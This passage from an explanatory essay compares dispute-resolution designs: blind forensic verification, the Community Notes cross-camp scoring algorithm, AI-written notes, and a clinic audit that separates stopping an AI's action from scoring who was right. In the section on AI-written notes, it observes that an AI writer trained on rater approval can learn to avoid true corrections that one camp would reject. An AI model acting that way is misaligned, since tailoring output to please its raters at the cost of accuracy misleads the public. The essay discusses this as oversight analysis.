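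In blind verification, a second examiner repeats the comparison without learning the first examiner's conclusion, so she cannot simply confirm it. In many laboratories, however, the verifier knows that conclusion. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, argue that this practice tends to reinforce errors and that laboratories should abandon it. They also describe a Rhode Island case in which three examiners declared a match between cartridge cases fired by different types of gun. An outside expert found the mistake, and Scientific American reports that nonblind verification had made the problem worse.

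The best evidence comes from real firearms casework, where the odds that two examiners disagreed were about five times as high when the second was blind, meaning they did not know the first one's answer. With that odds ratio, if examiners disagreed in 10% of nonblind checks, they would disagree in about 36% of blind ones. Some of the extra disagreements may be the second examiner's mistakes, so the figure does not show how many errors blind checks catch. But it does show that agreement means much less when the check is not blind. A Forensic Resources summary of a 2020 field study of firearms examiners also reports that higher-status examiners strongly influenced the outcome when two examiners discussed a case. This supports the benefit-claims rule's ban on review by subordinates.

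Ordinary verification looks better in fingerprint research. In a talk published by Crime Scene Investigator Network as *How Reliable Are Latent Fingerprint Examiners?*, a researcher reports that verifiers caught every false match they received, apparently even when they believed someone had already verified it. But the examiners did this work between cases and after hours, so they may have known it was a test and taken more care than usual.

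Laboratories can use blind verification routinely. Wortman (2018) describes how the US Army's crime laboratory applied it to every conclusion from its fingerprint comparisons, and treats examiners' time as the main resource needed to run it. Scurich and Albright favour blind checks over nonblind ones, but they say researchers urgently need to measure how well blind checks work.

### Agreement across camps

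It may be impossible to find a judge who has not taken a side on a divisive political question. X's Community Notes system lets partisans judge. Users write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes. A note appears publicly only if contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful, so no side can get a note published on its own.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original scoring method:

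1. Each contributor rates a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).
2. An algorithm predicts the rating that user u gives note n as μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n. Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is the user's generosity, and f_u and f_n are the user's and the note's viewpoints. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's score.
3. The algorithm chooses the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for values far from zero. The penalty is five times as heavy on μ, i_u and i_n as on the viewpoints, so the algorithm explains support by shared viewpoint wherever it can.
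4. It removes raters whose early ratings matched the notes' provisional labels less than 66% of the time, along with authors of poorly rated notes, and fits the values again.
5. A note with a score of at least 0.40 counts as helpful and becomes public.

The algorithm works out viewpoints from past ratings, so nobody has to declare their politics. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that the 0.40 threshold still applies and that a note's viewpoint score must now also lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

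An invented example shows the effect. Suppose 20 people rate a note, their viewpoints are all either +1 or −1, and the algorithm would expect each of them to give 0.2 to a typical note. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty on a note's score works like adding about nine neutral raters who give it nothing. With the rater values held fixed, the results are:

| Ratings | Note's score | Note's viewpoint | Meets both thresholds |
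|---|---|---|---|
| 20 "helpful", all from one camp | 0.12 | 0.62 | No |
| 10 "helpful" from one camp, 10 "not helpful" from the other | 0.21 | 0.46 | No |
| 10 "helpful" from each camp | 0.55 | 0 | Yes |

Unanimous support from one camp earns the lowest score, because the algorithm can attribute nearly all of it to a shared viewpoint. The number of ratings matters too. Four "helpful" ratings from each camp would give 0.38, just short of the threshold, and five from each would give 0.42.

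Wojcik and colleagues designed this rule mainly to avoid publishing bad notes, even if that meant missing good ones. If the post is the position under challenge, the rule reduces concession errors but allows more retention errors. In their survey, people who saw notes chosen by this kind of algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes chosen because at least 84% of raters found them helpful. The researchers worked for the company and tested only 38 notes, but the comparison suggests that requiring cross-camp agreement selects more informative notes than requiring a large majority.

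The rule is slow and leaves most notes unpublished. Laprevotte reports that about 9% of notes become public, on average 26 hours after the post. He found 529,847 unpublished notes that met every main condition except the score, and a third of them would have passed if similar ratings had kept arriving. Among the older notes in that third, 69% received no further ratings after three days. A minority of raters can also block a note by coordinating, and Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5–20% of raters did so.

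Part of the delay arises because the algorithm gives every rater equal influence after adjusting for viewpoint. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, give more weight to raters whose past ratings tracked the estimated quality of notes. Their method needed 26–40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy on popular notes. They had no independent measure of the truth, so they measured accuracy as agreement with the estimate from all the ratings. Neither version of the algorithm would detect a false belief shared by both camps.

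### Notes written by AI

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI systems write notes while only humans rate them. X opened Community Notes to AI writers that September. Unlike a blind verifier, raters can see that an AI wrote a note.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher, and right-leaning raters about 0.01 higher. But the AI's notes became public less often (13% versus 18%), probably because X gave AI writers access to posts only after users had flagged them, which left less time to collect ratings. Among raters who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes had a slightly higher average score (0.21 versus 0.18). The AI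 label therefore did not stop people from accepting AI corrections, although the study can't show how they would have rated the same notes without it.

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026, X's own AI writer was producing 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that became public. It used only 22% of the ratings, partly because it predicts which notes raters will like and deletes those that start badly. This saves volunteers' time, but it also trains the writer to satisfy the raters who judge it. The cross-camp rule makes it harder to succeed by appealing to one side, but the writer can still learn to avoid true corrections that one camp would reject.

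In one part of X's Community Notes system, an AI rules on objections to its own work. Since February 2026, X's Grok model has drafted "collaborative notes" and decided which of contributors' suggested changes to adopt. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes. Among revisions that adopted a suggestion, notes improved most when the suggestion had challenged the draft's main claim. Conceding important points can therefore improve the AI's notes, but the study does not show how often the AI wrongly rejected a challenge. Collaborative notes became public less often than other notes, largely because too few people rated them.

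### A combined design with an audit sample

A clinic does not have thousands of raters, but it can combine parts of the other procedures. Suppose a group of clinics handles 10,000 cases a year and adopts this protocol:

1. The overseer examines the patient and records her findings, her answer and her confidence in it.
2. The AI analyses the findings without seeing her answer. If it disagrees, the software shows her its objection and reasons without revealing the source.
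3. She rules, and her ruling takes effect at once.
4. The software picks 10% of all disagreements at random for a second person, who is not her subordinate. He studies the record, then sees the two answers and the reasons for each in random order. He decides which is right without knowing whose they are or how she ruled.

Hiding from an overseer whether an objection comes from the AI or a colleague should limit both distrust of AI and excessive trust in it. But if she knows nothing about the source, she cannot tell how much weight to give the objection. The software can show her how often the source has been right in similar disagreements. Some objections must really come from colleagues, or she will know that they all come from the AI.

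At the accuracy rates in the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the overseers and the AI would disagree in 2,600 of these 10,000. Suppose the overseers accept 40% of correct objections and 10% of mistaken ones. If the sample matches these rates exactly and the second person is always right, the audit finds:

| Overseer's ruling | Disagreements | Sampled | AI was right | Overseer was right first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
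| Kept her answer | 1,800 | 180 | 108 | 72 |
| Gave up her answer | 800 | 80 | 72 | 8 |

The AI was right in 180 of the sampled cases, and the overseers held firm in 108 of them, so the estimated rate of retention errors is 108/180, or 60% (95% confidence interval about 53–67%). The overseers were right in 80 cases and gave way in 8, so the estimated rate of concession errors is 8/80, or 10% (about 5–19%). Each estimate requires counts from both rows. If the clinics sample a larger share of one row than the other, they need to multiply each count by the number of disagreements in its row divided by the number sampled from that row before calculating the rates.

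The second person's own mistakes can distort the estimates. If he is right 90% of the time whichever side is correct, the audit would on average put retention errors at about 61% and concession errors at 16%. The concession figure is too high because overseers rarely give up a right answer, so even a few mistaken audits of their many correct concessions raise it considerably. The clinics can correct for his mistakes by measuring his accuracy on cases where later tests settled the diagnosis. A misconception he shares with the overseers is harder to correct for, and would hide some of their retention errors.

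Recording the overseers' confidence makes the audit more useful. If overseers who said they were 90% sure are right in only 40% of sampled disagreements, they should usually concede even when they feel that certain. The clinics would also need to audit some cases in which the overseer and the AI agreed, because neither will object when both make the same mistake.

Community Notes contributors normally choose which notes to rate, but Laprevotte also used ratings from a sample of the rater population to compare the notes that X published with those his proposed alternative rule would have published. An organisation can likewise use a sample to evaluate a new rule before adopting it.

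The audit requires 260 extra rulings a year, compared with 2,600 if a second person ruled on every disagreement. It leaves most individual mistakes uncorrected, so the clinics still have to act on the results. For example, if overseers often wrongly hold firm in one type of dispute, the clinics might send every dispute of that type to a second person.

### Stopping an action and scoring a dispute

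Some people may object that a responsible human must have the last word. The combined design preserves this, because the overseer's ruling takes effect at once. It takes away only her power to decide, for the record, who was right. The argument for separating these powers is:

1. Someone must be able to stop an AI's action immediately, and the person on the spot who will answer for the result is often the best choice.
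2. She needs this power before anyone knows who is right, so it cannot depend on her being right.
3. The score can wait for test results or a second opinion. It also affects many later cases, because developers use such scores to train the AI and to decide how far to trust it.
4. A party is likely to score her own dispute in her own favour, and the error spreads to everyone who relies on the score.
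5. She should therefore keep the power to stop the action while someone else decides who was right.

Community Notes divides power differently, since raters both score the notes and decide which ones appear. But it shows that humans can keep control without letting any single party make the final decision. Miller and colleagues describe its founding principle as control by users rather than by the platform or an AI.

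The separation works best when stopping is the safer choice, as when an engineer halts an AI's change to a program that already works. It works less well when the AI recommends a cancer test and the overseer refuses, because her refusal may leave the patient untreated. In such cases, either person could be allowed to order the test, while dismissing the AI's recommendation would require both. That would reduce retention errors but increase unnecessary tests.

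Having someone else rule before anyone acts causes delay, which is a serious objection. A patient in an 11-minute consultation cannot wait 72 hours for an appeal, and a correction that appears a day after a misleading post misses many of its readers. Scoring decisions afterwards avoids the delay but helps only later patients. When a decision is urgent and irreversible, keeping a second person on call may be justified.

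Expertise may also be scarce. A remote clinic may have only one clinician, who must then rule on her own cases under something like the courts' rule of necessity. Someone elsewhere can still score a sample of her decisions later if the record is good enough. But in a small specialty, the only qualified reviewers may be her friends, rivals or former students, and they may recognise her cases even without her name.

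Adding people can also weaken each person's sense of responsibility. An overseer may take less care if she expects someone else to catch her mistakes, and a second checker may assume the first was careful. Under the combined design, the overseer remains solely responsible for the immediate decision, and she knows nobody will review most of her rulings. The audit could still make her too cautious if she expects blame whenever it finds against her, and she might concede to the AI because following it is easier to defend. Clinics can reduce this pressure by using audit results to improve the procedure, not to rank individuals, and they should not let an auditor's pay depend on which side he favours.
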